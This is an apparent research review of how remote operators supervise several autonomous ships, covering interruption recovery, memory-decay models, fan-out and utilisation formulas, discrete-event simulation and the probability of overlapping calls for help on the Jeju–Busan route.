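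The evidence for adding a side task is mixed. Cummings told MIT News that occasional busywork or distraction might keep operators engaged. But waiting for a telephone call made Mackworth's participants perform worse, and manual tasks made Parasuraman's participants complacent. Kelley and colleagues tested an extra tracking task and, separately, five minutes of bright light before the watch and again at the break. They couldn't tell whether either helped because each group had only five to ten people. Side tasks also delay an operator's response when something happens. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on automated cars in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control.

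Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried using scheduled chimes to get operators to keep glancing back at their screens. Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention, and some participants found them confusing because they were already watching.

These students were unusually attentive, distracted only 12% of the time, so the chimes had little distraction to reduce. The most distracted student scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them, which Mkrtchyan and colleagues take as a sign that reminders could help people like him. But his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first, so this one person's result is weak evidence. Requiring the operator to answer a question, such as which vessel will pass closest in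 the next half hour, might work better than a chime because the operator couldn't answer without looking, but this hasn't been tested.

The most radical remedy is to stop asking the operator to watch. In Porathe's concept, the automation calls an operator who may have been idle for a long time and shows its proposal on the screen. This replaces spotting rare signals, which people do badly, with answering calls, which they do better. The NTNU results support the idea, since warnings led to earlier takeovers. The approach also suits a centre with many quiet ships, because the time needed for checks no longer grows with the fleet.

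The operator still starts out of the loop. Porathe thinks that someone who has been busy with another ship is likely to need minutes rather than seconds to get back into it, so the automation has to alert the operator early and keep the ship safe in the meantime. It must also detect when it needs help. If it misses a small boat, it won't send an alert, and if the centre has stopped routine watching, nobody else will notice the boat either.

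People also may not understand what an alarm means. Porathe describes the cruise ship Viking Sky, whose generators raised 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine one morning in March 2019. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon the generators shut down in a storm, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding with 1,373 people aboard.

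## What does it cost to move attention from one ship to another?

An operator who answers calls instead of watching screens spends her shift switching between ships. Each switch takes longer than the decision that prompted it, because she has to leave one ship in good order, work out what is happening on another, and then return to the first after it has moved. In laboratory experiments, people needed up to a few extra seconds to resume a simple task after an interruption. The delay is probably much longer with ships, though none of the simulator experiments described above timed it separately.

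### One switch from start to finish

Suppose the operator in the invented watch wants to slow the container ship from 12 knots to 10, so that a ferry can clear a narrow passage before the container ship arrives. She has worked out the new speed but hasn't entered it when the bulk carrier alerts her. The times below are invented too.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the bulk carrier's call | 5 s |
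| Leave the container ship in a safe state | 15 s |
| Find the bulk carrier's displays | 10 s |
| Work out where it is, what is near it and what its automation has been doing | 60 s |
| Decide and act | 90 s |
| Return to the container ship, update her picture of it and act | 45 s |
| Total | 225 s |

The decision takes 90 seconds and everything else takes 135, so a staffing plan based only on decision time would leave out more than half of the work. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) estimate how many drones one person can control in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They similarly count the operator's reorientation and lost situation awareness as waiting time for the vehicle.

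The operator can easily make a mistake when she turns her attention away from the container ship. She can enter the new speed first or keep the old one, and either may be safe for a few minutes. A half-finished change is more dangerous, and at MARIN it led to groundings. Research reviewed in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) suggests that people cope better when they can choose when to switch, but a call with a short deadline removes that choice.

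Finding the right display can also take time. Man and Persson visited a centre where each workstation had up to 13 screens, and the navigation, alarm, power and camera systems all worked differently.

By the time the operator looks at the container ship again, it has travelled about a kilometre, and the ferry may have cleared the passage or stopped in it. She has to remember what she was about to do and check whether it still makes sense. She may forget to go back at all, because no alarm sounds for an order she never entered.

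### Why an interrupted intention fades

Resumption lag is the delay between returning to an interrupted task and the first useful action on it. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain it by treating a goal, such as "slow the container ship to 10 knots", as an ordinary memory that fades when nobody uses it. They give its strength, or activation, as

m = ln(n/√T)

where *m* is the activation, *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind since forming it, and *T* is the time since then. Their simulation allows about ten retrievals a second.

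Suppose the operator concentrates on the speed change for four seconds, so that *n* is 40 and *m* = ln(40/√4) = 3.00. The bulk carrier's call then stops her thinking about the speed change altogether.

| Interruption | *T* | Activation on return |
|---|---|---|
| Short (12 s) | 16 s | ln(40/4) = 2.30 |
| Long (396 s, or just over six and a half minutes) | 400 s | ln(40/20) = 0.69 |

The goal fades quickly at first and then more slowly. Activation drops by 0.69 whenever *T* quadruples, so it falls as much in the first 12 seconds away as in the five minutes between *T* = 100 and *T* = 400.

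These values mean little on their own, since measuring *T* in minutes would shift them all by the same amount. The comparison between goals is what counts, because people act on whichever goal is most active at the time. If the operator formed a goal for the bulk carrier in the same way 100 seconds before going back, its activation is ln(40/10) = 1.39. That is higher than the container ship's 0.69, so she is likely to return to one ship with the other still on her mind. (Activation also fluctuates at random, so the weaker goal sometimes wins.)

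Rehearsal would help. If she spent another four seconds of the long interruption thinking about the container ship, *n* would double to 80 and the ship's activation would rise to 1.39, the same as the bulk carrier's.

A cue on the screen can also remind the operator of her goal, but only if she noticed the cue together with the goal before she left and the cue is still there when she returns. This is a problem when supervising ships, because their displays change while she is away.

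Altmann and Trafton tested their model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. The disks stay put until somebody moves them, so the formula describes how an intention fades but not how quickly an operator's knowledge of a ship's situation goes out of date.

### The length and difficulty of the interruption

Several experiments have measured resumption lag directly. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008), students programmed a simulated video recorder and repeatedly broke off to follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006), participants solved a disk puzzle and were interrupted with questions about their mood. In *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004), 96 students planned missions for simulated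 tanks and occasionally stopped to classify targets on a radar screen.

| Experiment | Interruption | Next action without an interruption | Next action after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | 3 s or 58 s | 0.9 s (from a separate group) | About 1.2 s or 1.8 s |
| Hodgetts and Jones | 6 s or 18 s | 2.7 s | 4.9 s or 6.1 s |
| Altmann and Trafton | 30–45 s | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |

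Monk and colleagues' results follow the curve 1,032 + 189.4 ln(*x*) milliseconds, where *x* is the length of the interruption in seconds. The curve rises steeply and starts to level off between 13 and 23 seconds, much as the theory predicts. Participants also made more mistakes after longer interruptions, taking a wrong next step 2% of the time after three seconds away and 10% after 58 seconds.

The levelling off may explain why an older experiment found that neither a 30-second interruption nor one of almost three minutes hurt performance. Monk and colleagues suggest that most of the fading had happened by 30 seconds, and that the measures were too coarse to detect a short delay.

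People took longer to resume a task after harder interruptions. In another of their experiments, 36 students were interrupted by a blank screen, the aeroplane task, or a task in which they had to remember letters and compare each with the one before. They took 1.32 seconds to resume after the blank screen, 1.61 seconds after the aeroplane task and 1.79 seconds after the letter task. The error rate was 6% after the letter task and no more than 2% after the others. Hodgetts and Jones found that participants took 4.1 seconds to resume after a mood question and 5.1 seconds after a short logic problem, although the two interruptions lasted about the same time.

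This suggests that taking direct control of a barge would disrupt a remote operator's plans for the other ships more than approving a simple turn would, even if both took a minute. She has almost no chance to think about them while steering.

However, the absolute times are a poor guide to ships. If the curve continued to ten-minute interruptions, it would predict a resumption lag of only 2.2 seconds. Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about interruptions longer than one minute, and their video recorder stayed as participants had left it. A ship at 12 knots covers two nautical miles in ten minutes. A returning operator would probably spend most of the time finding out what had changed, which these experiments didn't require.

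In the NTNU ferry experiment, operators with three ferries and no warning could take over in time when they had 60 seconds but not when they had 20, which suggests that a complete switch can take tens of seconds. That time includes noticing the danger and finding the right ferry, so it isn't a measure of resumption lag alone.

### A few seconds before leaving

People may find it easier to return to a task if they have a moment to prepare before leaving it. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, propose that people use the gap between an alert and the interruption to fix in memory what they were about to do. A ringing telephone provides such a gap, because people can let it ring before answering.

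Altmann and Trafton's tank experiments compared participants who could still see the task during a gap of two, four, six or eight seconds with participants who saw a blank screen. Those who could see the task resumed it reliably faster only when the gap lasted eight seconds. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the difference seems to come from slower resumption after a long blank screen rather than faster resumption after a long look at the task.

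Hodgetts and Jones found that a much shorter gap helped. In their cue experiments, the interruption either covered the puzzle immediately, covered it after a two-second pause, or appeared in a corner and left the puzzle in view. People resumed faster after the pause than after the immediate interruption, and about as fast as when they could see the puzzle throughout. So how people leave a task may matter more than whether it stays on the screen.

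How the alert looks matters too. In a small pilot study, Hodgetts and Jones announced the interruption by changing the background colour, and performance got worse. They concluded that the change distracted people from the details they needed to remember. An alarm that turns the whole desk red could also distract an operator halfway through a manoeuvre on another ship. Unless the alert is extremely urgent, it would be better to show it at the edge of the display and let the operator finish or cancel the current order first.

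### Mistaking one ship's facts for another's

A ferry operator who has just read that one ferry's battery is at 80% may assume the same of the next ferry, whose battery is at 35%. Man and Persson call this the carryover effect and credit the description to Fan and colleagues (2020). The experts and experienced mariners Man and Persson interviewed consistently saw it as a hidden risk of supervising several ships.

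So far this is a fear rather than a measured effect. Man and Persson recorded people's worries but didn't count such mistakes. The "ship confusion" at MARIN is only indirect support, because the control window contributed to it and the operators there may have known the facts about each ship.

The memory theory makes it plausible that an operator would confuse one ship with another. A recently used goal can be stronger in memory than an older one, and Altmann and Trafton note that a cue works less well when a person links it to several goals. An operator supervising three sister ferries with identical screens has to link the same cues to three sets of facts. But the theory was built to explain goals in a puzzle, and nobody has used it to predict how often operators would confuse ships.

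An experimenter could measure the carryover effect by asking the same SAGAT question about each ship. A wrong answer about one ship that would be right for another might be a carryover, but it might also be a coincidence. If the question has four possible answers and the correct answer differs between the two ships, one in three random mistakes would match the other ship's answer. Only a clearly higher share would be evidence that operators were transferring facts between ships.

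### Staying too long with the ship in trouble

Attentional tunnelling is a failure to switch attention when necessary. The operator stays with the ship in trouble and doesn't notice that a second ship needs her.

Operators in the MARIN and Oslofjord studies concentrated on one ship, which isn't always a mistake. If a barge is about to hit a quay and a bulk carrier has a minor engine alarm, the operator should stay with the barge. But she can make that choice only if she knows about the alarm. Concentration becomes tunnelling when she stops checking whether another ship has become more urgent.

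The theory suggests one possible cause. Altmann and Trafton think it is useful for a goal to fade, because fading makes people reconsider what they should be doing. A ship in trouble may keep the goal from fading, because it needs one action after another and each action brings the same goal back to mind. This explanation is a guess that goes beyond their experiments.

A proper test would put a second ship in danger while the operator was dealing with the first, and compare how quickly she noticed with her response to the same danger on a calm watch. MUNIN's third round came close to this, but no response times were published. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* describes a suitable measure from drone research, which involves asking a pilot where particular drones are and timing how long the pilot's gaze takes to respond as the number of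 drones grows. An experimenter could time a remote operator's gaze in the same way, asking about one ship while she was busy with another.

Regular glances at the fleet would help, but a five-second look every half minute takes a sixth of the operator's time. She can spare that time while considering a proposed turn in open water, but probably not while docking a ship by hand.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

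The best-supported aid is a summary of what changed while the operator was away. In *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (2014), Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings tested an interactive timeline of past events, shown on a side display, for a commander overseeing a team of drone operators. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* reports that people recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with this aid. Pilot studies in the thesis *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* had suggested a similar benefit.

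The details of the summary probably matter a lot. *Assisting interruption recovery in supervisory control of multiple UAVS* notes that earlier tools had "limited success" and describes two new ones based on replaying what happened. Replay is slow for an emergency, since ten minutes of events take a minute to watch even at ten times normal speed. With a timeline, the operator can go straight to the course change or the new vessel nearby. But a commander supervises people who each look after their own drones, so the benefit may differ for someone supervising three ships alone.

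Porathe proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop" display that opens automatically when a ship raises an alarm. It would show only what the operator needs for that problem, which could shorten both the search for the right screen and the minute spent working out the situation. Its main weakness, according to Porathe, is that it will show the wrong information and waste time if the automation misdiagnoses the problem. The concept is untested. It also covers only the switch to the ship that raised the alarm, and the operator needs similar help when she returns to the ship she left.

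The evidence for giving all ships the same display layout is indirect. Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed a puzzle more slowly when the experimenters changed its visual cues during the interruption. A consistent layout keeps the speed and the route where the operator expects them, but identical screens might worsen the carryover effect. A sensible compromise would be to keep every instrument in the same place but show each ship's name in large type and give each ship its own colour, though this combination needs testing.

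A marker of the last unfinished step, such as "speed change to 10 knots not entered", may help the operator remember what she was doing, but the evidence is weak. Hodgetts and Jones describe two studies in which people searched a list of book titles with either a highlighter or a reminder of the item they were looking for. The benefits were small, possibly because the list stayed largely in view during the interruptions and was already enough of a reminder. They also cite studies in which making notes or rehearsing before an interruption made performance worse, so the software should record the step automatically. It should also show how old the marker is, because a speed that was right six minutes ago may now bring the ship into a passage at the same time as a ferry.

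Separate screens for the fleet and the ship in trouble might reduce tunnelling. The interface in Yang (2026), *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, shows the fleet and its priorities on the left, the selected event on the right, and each vessel's status on a smaller screen. Two people from Cstrider, the ferry project Yang designed it for, found its general logic understandable. Their review didn't test whether an operator busy with the right screen would notice a change on the left.

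The most direct protection against tunnelling is a second person who watches the whole fleet, because this doesn't depend on the busy operator looking up. The ship studies described here didn't measure how well this works, and the timing of the handover is likely to matter. At one centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup stepped in only during a critical event. If a backup needs a minute to understand each ship, five ships take five minutes. A colleague who has been following the fleet avoids most of that delay, but using two people to watch six ships means only three ships per person.

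## How many ships does the arithmetic of neglect time allow?

Suppose an operator can leave each of her ships alone for 25 minutes before it needs five minutes of her attention. While one ship runs by itself, she has time to attend to five others, so she can supervise six in all. In a port approach, she may be able to leave a ship alone for only three minutes, which is too short to give a second ship its five minutes, so she can supervise only one.

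The calculation comes from research on ground robots. It shows what the number of ships per operator depends on, but it is less useful for setting that number, because the result changes with how neglect time and interaction time are measured and how evenly the ships' needs are spread over the watch.

### Where the formula comes from

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich begin with how well a robot performs after the operator looks away. A simple robot heading for a target makes good progress at first, but eventually it runs into a tree and stops. The designer chooses the lowest acceptable level of performance. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot takes to fall below that level, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must spend on it before leaving it alone again.

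Each robot takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. Fan-out (FO), the number of robots she can serve, is the inverse of that share:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the "plus one" by comparing neglect time (NT) with interaction time (IT). NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can deal with during one robot's neglect period, and the neglected robot adds one to the total. The result is rounded down to a whole number of ships.

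Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, deciding what to do and giving the command. They suspect that working out the situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

Counting only the decision time inflates the number of ships. In the invented switch to the bulk carrier, the decision took 90 seconds but the whole switch took 225. With a neglect time of 25 minutes, the formula gives 17 ships using the decision time alone and seven using the whole switch. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz estimated both the intervention time and the time needed to acquire situation awareness to judge whether one person could handle several semi-autonomous vehicles.

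Neglect time is harder to define for a ship than for a robot in a maze. Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's performance by its progress, but they admit that this can mislead, because a robot may approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. A ship can likewise be on schedule while heading for a shoal. The threshold for a ship should therefore concern safety, such as the chance that something has gone wrong unnoticed. The simulator experiments with ships described above give no such neglect times, so the values used here are assumptions.

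### Did MUNIN arrive at six ships this way?

The figures of 25 and five minutes seem to match the five-minute routine that Arholm reports for MUNIN's six ships. But if the half hour of general watching after each round counts as neglect, each ship goes 55 minutes between checks and the formula gives 12 ships (55/5 + 1). The ten-minute hourly checks in the other account of MUNIN give six (50/10 + 1).

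There is no good evidence that MUNIN's researchers reasoned like this. Arholm credits the five-minute routine to Man and colleagues, and points out that MacKinnon and colleagues don't explain in the project's final report where either the number or the routine came from.

The match would prove little anyway, because the formula will return six ships if its input is a six-ship timetable. The centre chooses the interval between checks, whereas neglect time depends on the ship and the water around it and has to be measured.

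### Adding the time that ships spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to a ship the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell allow for two kinds of delay. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add both to the interaction time, as waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

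With five minutes of waiting for each interaction, the six ships in open water become three. The values below are again assumed, in minutes.

| Waters | NT | IT | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with WT = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 25 | 5 | 6 | 3.5, so three ships |
| Coastal traffic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Port approach | 3 | 5 | 1.6, so one ship | 1.3, so one ship |

Cummings and Mitchell measured the delays in a simulated bombing mission. Twelve people, most of them with flying experience, each supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13. On average, vehicles waited 35 seconds in the queue and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed the problem. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

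When the researchers put the delays from the harder session into the formula, the predicted number of drones fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. So even when the automation acts on its own, operators lose track of vehicles that need attention for other reasons.

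A planning tool that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes did surprisingly badly, because operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Software that prompts operators to smooth out the next hour's workload could easily cause the same problem in a remote operation centre.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Only three people used each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. It also isn't clear whether the average waits are for each event or for a whole session. (The two averages add up to almost exactly five minutes, but that is no reason to expect a five-minute wait on ships.)

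Another problem is that the formula adds a ship's time in the queue to the interaction time, even though the operator is working on another ship during that wait. This penalises slow service but doesn't measure how much work she can do. The penalty makes more sense for the second kind of delay, when she has time to help but doesn't know that she should. Neither formula accounts for the ship's response deadline, which determines whether a wait is harmless or dangerous. Cummings and Mitchell present their version as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

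### An operator who is always busy

If each ship needs five minutes of attention in every half-hour cycle, six ships take up all of the operator's time. She cannot take a break, and if one interaction takes six minutes, she is late for every ship after it.

Utilisation is the share of time that an operator is busy. For *N* identical ships it is *N* × IT/(NT + IT), or *N*/FO, so an operator whose fleet is as large as the fan-out is busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In one, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles to new targets. With 16, they did worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

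If 70% is the limit, an operator should supervise no more than 0.7 × FO ships. For the ships in open water that is 4.2, so four instead of six. This simple correction probably gives a better starting point than the fan-out itself, though the threshold comes from military simulations and might be different for ships.

The utilisation test needs a clear rule about what counts as busy and a short averaging period. Cummings and Mitchell count perception as well as thinking and acting, so on a generous reading an operator who watches her screens conscientiously is busy all the time. Averaged over its full 70 minutes, the invented watch would pass the test with a utilisation of 69%, but its utilisation over the last ten minutes is 170%.

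Low utilisation doesn't prove safety either. The four vehicles in the four-hour boredom study needed so little work that, by this arithmetic, one person could supervise 140 of them before reaching 70% utilisation. Yet some participants supervising only four missed both hostile targets. They had plenty of time but didn't use it, and the basic fan-out formula can't represent that.

### How the predictions fared with simulated robots

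In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without operators. They placed simulated robots at random in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept making progress. The times were too long because real users redirected robots early when they saw dead ends coming. Users also set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with hard ones.

So Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command, and divided that by the interaction time. The two versions of the formula agree if a robot keeps working while its operator interacts with it, because activity time is then NT + IT. This would fit a ship that keeps sailing while the operator considers a proposed turn.

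The researchers then held races. In each of the first two, groups of eight people searched mazes with 18 robots available, and the researchers used the average number of robots in motion as the fan-out.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% of maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% of maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a way round nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

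Better automation and emptier surroundings raised fan-out, as the theory predicts. Fan-out for the best robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97 when a smaller screen forced people to scroll.

This tests the equation only indirectly. Olsen and Wood couldn't time how long people spent thinking about a robot, so they calculated the interaction time from the fan-out and checked whether it was the same for all three robots, which had identical controls. The times matched in both of these races, at about three seconds, but not with the smaller screen. They conclude that the equation captures many of the effects but that the real relationships are more complicated.

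Crandall and colleagues tried to predict how a team would perform from data on its individual robots. They measured neglect and interaction with one group of 13 people and used the results to predict how quickly another 24 would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones people with the less capable robots finished much sooner than predicted, because they spread the robots out, waited for a target to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. The method still ranked the different teams in almost the right order. That would make it useful for comparing two designs for a remote operation centre, although an operator could not ignore ships the way these people ignored the robots they didn't need.

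*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports the most direct test of fan-out. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze that blew up after eight minutes. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside. Teams of four to six robots did best. The researchers then asked what each method would have predicted from data on only one team size.

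| Method | Predicted best team (observed: four to six robots) |
|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with the team measured; about 4 from eight-robot teams |
| NT/IT + 1 | Rose with the team measured; between 4 and 6 only from six- and eight-robot teams |
| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | Similar from every team size, but too low |
| Estimated performance for each team size | 3, 3, 5 and 3 from teams of two, four, six and eight |

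The basic formula failed because neglect time isn't a fixed property of the robot. People with only two robots fussed over them and kept changing their routes, which cut the neglect periods short. With eight, they left each robot alone until it reached its goal. (Larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, so the journeys were longer.)

Neglect time is hard to measure in advance, which makes it hard to predict how many ships one operator can supervise. Tests of the automation without an operator are likely to make neglect time look too long, as Olsen and Wood found. Trials with one ship per operator may make it look too short, because an operator with a single ship has time to interfere. The best place to measure it is a centre where each operator already supervises about the number of ships in question, but by then a prediction is of little use.

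Crandall and Cummings note that the best team size also depends on the value of an object compared with the value of a robot. Teams of six and eight robots collected only about three more objects than teams of two, and they lost significantly more robots than the smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings's score deducted one object for each lost robot. A ship is worth far more than one delivery, so an owner who used the same method with realistic costs would probably choose a smaller team than the one that gets the most work done.

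### What the averages leave out

The most serious objection to the formula is that demands for attention bunch together. Suppose a ship can go five minutes without attention half of the time and 45 minutes the other half. Its average neglect time is 25 minutes, so the formula still gives six ships. But an operator with six ships returns to each one only after 25 minutes, and half of the time the ship will have needed attention for 20 minutes by then.

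Crandall and colleagues suggest dealing with this by replacing the average with a confidence level, such as 90% confidence that the robot won't fail. For this ship, the cautious neglect time is five minutes, which reduces the fan-out from six to two. The cautious figure is more sensible for safety, but it still doesn't cover several ships needing the operator at the same moment, which can happen even when each has a long neglect time.

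Neglect time also depends on where the ship is. In Olsen and Wood's races, clearing about a third of the obstacles raised the fan-out of the best robots from five to nine, and lighter traffic probably has a similar effect at sea. Slower robots also had higher fan-outs, because they took longer to get into trouble. A centre can therefore calculate a fan-out for a stretch of water at a given speed, but a single figure for a whole voyage would be too low for the ocean or too high for the harbour.

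The formula assumes identical ships. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues require each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Take three ships with these assumed times, in minutes:

| Ship | NT | IT | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk carrier | 55 | 5 | 8% |
| Container ship | 25 | 5 | 17% |
| Ferry | 4 | 2 | 33% |

The operator is busy 58% of the time, well below the 70% limit. But the team still fails the test, because the ferry can be left alone for only four minutes and an interaction with either of the other ships takes five. She could break off to help the ferry, but she would then have the problems of an interrupted task, including resumption lag. In this case a centre would do better to give the ferry to another operator than to reduce the total number of ships.

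The evidence is mixed on whether interaction time grows with the number of ships. Olsen and Goodrich expect it to, because the operator has more ships to choose from and more situations to keep apart. Olsen and Wood found some support for this when they made one type of robot faster. Fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the calculated interaction time fell from 3.51 to 2.53 seconds, as expected if smaller teams are easier to keep track of. But in Crandall and Cummings' experiment, interaction times were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, perhaps because people hurried. Automation could also point the operator to the ship that most needs attention, which would shorten her search but not the time she needs to understand the problem.

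The last assumption is that ships need attention independently of one another, which can easily be false for ships near each other. If two of them meet the same fishing fleet or lose the same data link, they will need the operator at the same time, however long their average neglect times are.

### Simulating the watch instead

A discrete-event simulation models many individual watches instead of using averages. The program moves from one event to the next, draws each duration at random from a realistic range, and tracks what every ship is doing.

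Suppose the program draws 12 minutes as the time until the container ship's next call, 14 for the barge and 40 for the bulk carrier. At minute 12 the simulated operator turns to the container ship, and the program draws six minutes for the work. The barge calls at minute 14 and waits. The operator finishes at minute 18, takes a minute to find the barge's displays and reaches it at minute 19, five minutes after its call. The program records the wait, draws new times and continues to the end of the watch. Unlike an average, the results of thousands of simulated watches show the centre how often a ship waited longer than it safely could.

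Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, draw these values from logs of real operators. The logs provide samples of how a vehicle behaves while the operator attends to it and after she leaves it, how long she takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one she chooses. The program gives more weight to samples from similar situations at a similar point in the mission. The researchers report that the models described the observed teams accurately and could predict the effects of changing the displays or the automation.

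Simulation deals with several of the objections. It can handle bunching because the simulated calls come at irregular times, and a modeller can give each ship its own range of values and change them when the ship enters busier water. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes related work on one operator supervising a mixed team of aircraft, surface craft and underwater craft.

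A simulation can also model an operator who slows down as she gets busier. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found experimentally that vehicles waited longer for attention when utilisation was high. Adding this relationship to the simulation made it reproduce the data more accurately and improved its predictions for teams with a different mix of vehicles. The experiment had 74 participants, which makes its evidence stronger than that of most experiments on fan-out.

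In the maze experiment, Crandall and Cummings' simulation followed the observed trends in objects collected and robots lost, which the simple formulas don't predict separately, though it predicted slightly worse results than were observed. It was least reliable when data from teams of two were used to predict results for large teams, because people chose and neglected robots differently when they had more of them. A centre that wants to simulate six ships should therefore collect data with at least two or three ships per operator, and preferably with several fleet sizes.

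Rare emergencies are harder to simulate. If the logs contain no thruster failure, the program will never draw one, and the simulated watches will look safer than real ones. The modeller has to add such events by hand and guess how often they happen and how long they take. The results that matter most for safety therefore depend on that guess, however precise the output looks.

### Working backwards from a ratio

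The formula may be more useful in reverse, to calculate how long each ship must run without attention for a proposed ratio of ships to operators. Coventry University reported in 2025 that one remote supervisor could handle five automated road vehicles efficiently without being overwhelmed. For five vehicles, neglect time must be at least four times the interaction time, or about six times to keep the supervisor below 70% utilisation. If each intervention takes two minutes, staying below 70% means each vehicle must run for about 12 minutes between interventions.

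An owner who plans three ships per operator can do the same calculation. With five-minute interactions, each ship must run for ten minutes without attention if the operator never pauses, or a little over 16 minutes at 70% utilisation. If trials show that ships on a coastal route regularly need someone sooner than that, three ships are too many for that route. If they don't, three may still be too many, because the ships may need the operator at the same time.

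## What happens when several ships need help at once?

If the ships' problems are unrelated, two ships will seldom need the same operator at once, and a colleague on standby can usually take the second call. Standby cover isn't enough when one cause, such as fog or a lost data link, makes the whole fleet need help at once. A centre with few enough operators to save money can't answer every ship quickly then, so the ships have to be able to wait safely.

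### Ten ships between Jeju and Busan

*Autonomous Ship's Remote Operation Situation Occurrence Probability Estimation Model* (Hwang, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often calls for help would overlap on the route between the South Korean ports of Jeju and Busan. The study used a month of position reports from October 2021 to follow ships 150 to 200 metres long, about the size of the autonomous ships now under development. A ship counted as needing help when it was three minutes or less from passing within 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) of another vessel.

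| Waters | Total sailing time | Time needing help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to Jeju | 3,768 min | 24 min | 0.64% |
| Open coastal water | 304,517 min | 903 min | 0.30% |
| Approach to Busan | 17,341 min | 681 min | 3.93% |

The researchers then simulated ten autonomous ships making the trip together, 100,000 times over, using these shares as the chance that any one ship needs help. They assumed that each ship in difficulty would occupy one operator. Off Busan, exactly one ship needed help in 27.0% of cases, two in 4.95% and three in 0.54%. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives different percentages for Busan, which don't follow from the table.)

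A textbook formula gives almost the same answer. If each of *n* ships needs help with probability *p*, and no ship's trouble affects another's, the chance that exactly *k* need help at once is

P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* ships out of *n*. There are 45 ways to pick two ships out of ten, so for Busan P(2) = 45 × 0.0393² × 0.9607⁸ ≈ 0.050.

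| Ships needing help off Busan | Simulation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 27.4% |
| 2 | 4.95% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.54% | 0.55% |

The close match means that the simulation treats the ships as independent, like ten separate rolls of a die. It also means that anyone can redo the calculation for another fleet without a simulation. These are the results for one operator whose ships are all off Busan:

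| Ships | Pairs of ships | Time when two or more need help | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.15% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.45% | 6.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.1% | 30 |
| 10 | 45 | 5.6% | 81 |

Overlaps, when two ships need help at once, grow roughly with the number of pairs of ships, which rises much faster than the number of ships. Going from three ships to six makes overlaps nearly five times as common. An owner whose operators cope well with three ships therefore can't assume that six would be only twice as hard.

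### What the near-collision count leaves out

Under the Korean definition, a ship counts as needing help very late, three minutes before a near-collision. By then, a 200-metre ship has few options left, and an operator who has been busy elsewhere may need most of the remaining time just to understand the situation. A centre would want her to start much earlier. If each case occupied her for five times as long as the study counts, the share for Busan would rise from 3.93% to about 20%. With three ships, she would have overlapping calls 10% of the time instead of 0.45%, and with ten ships, 61% of the time.

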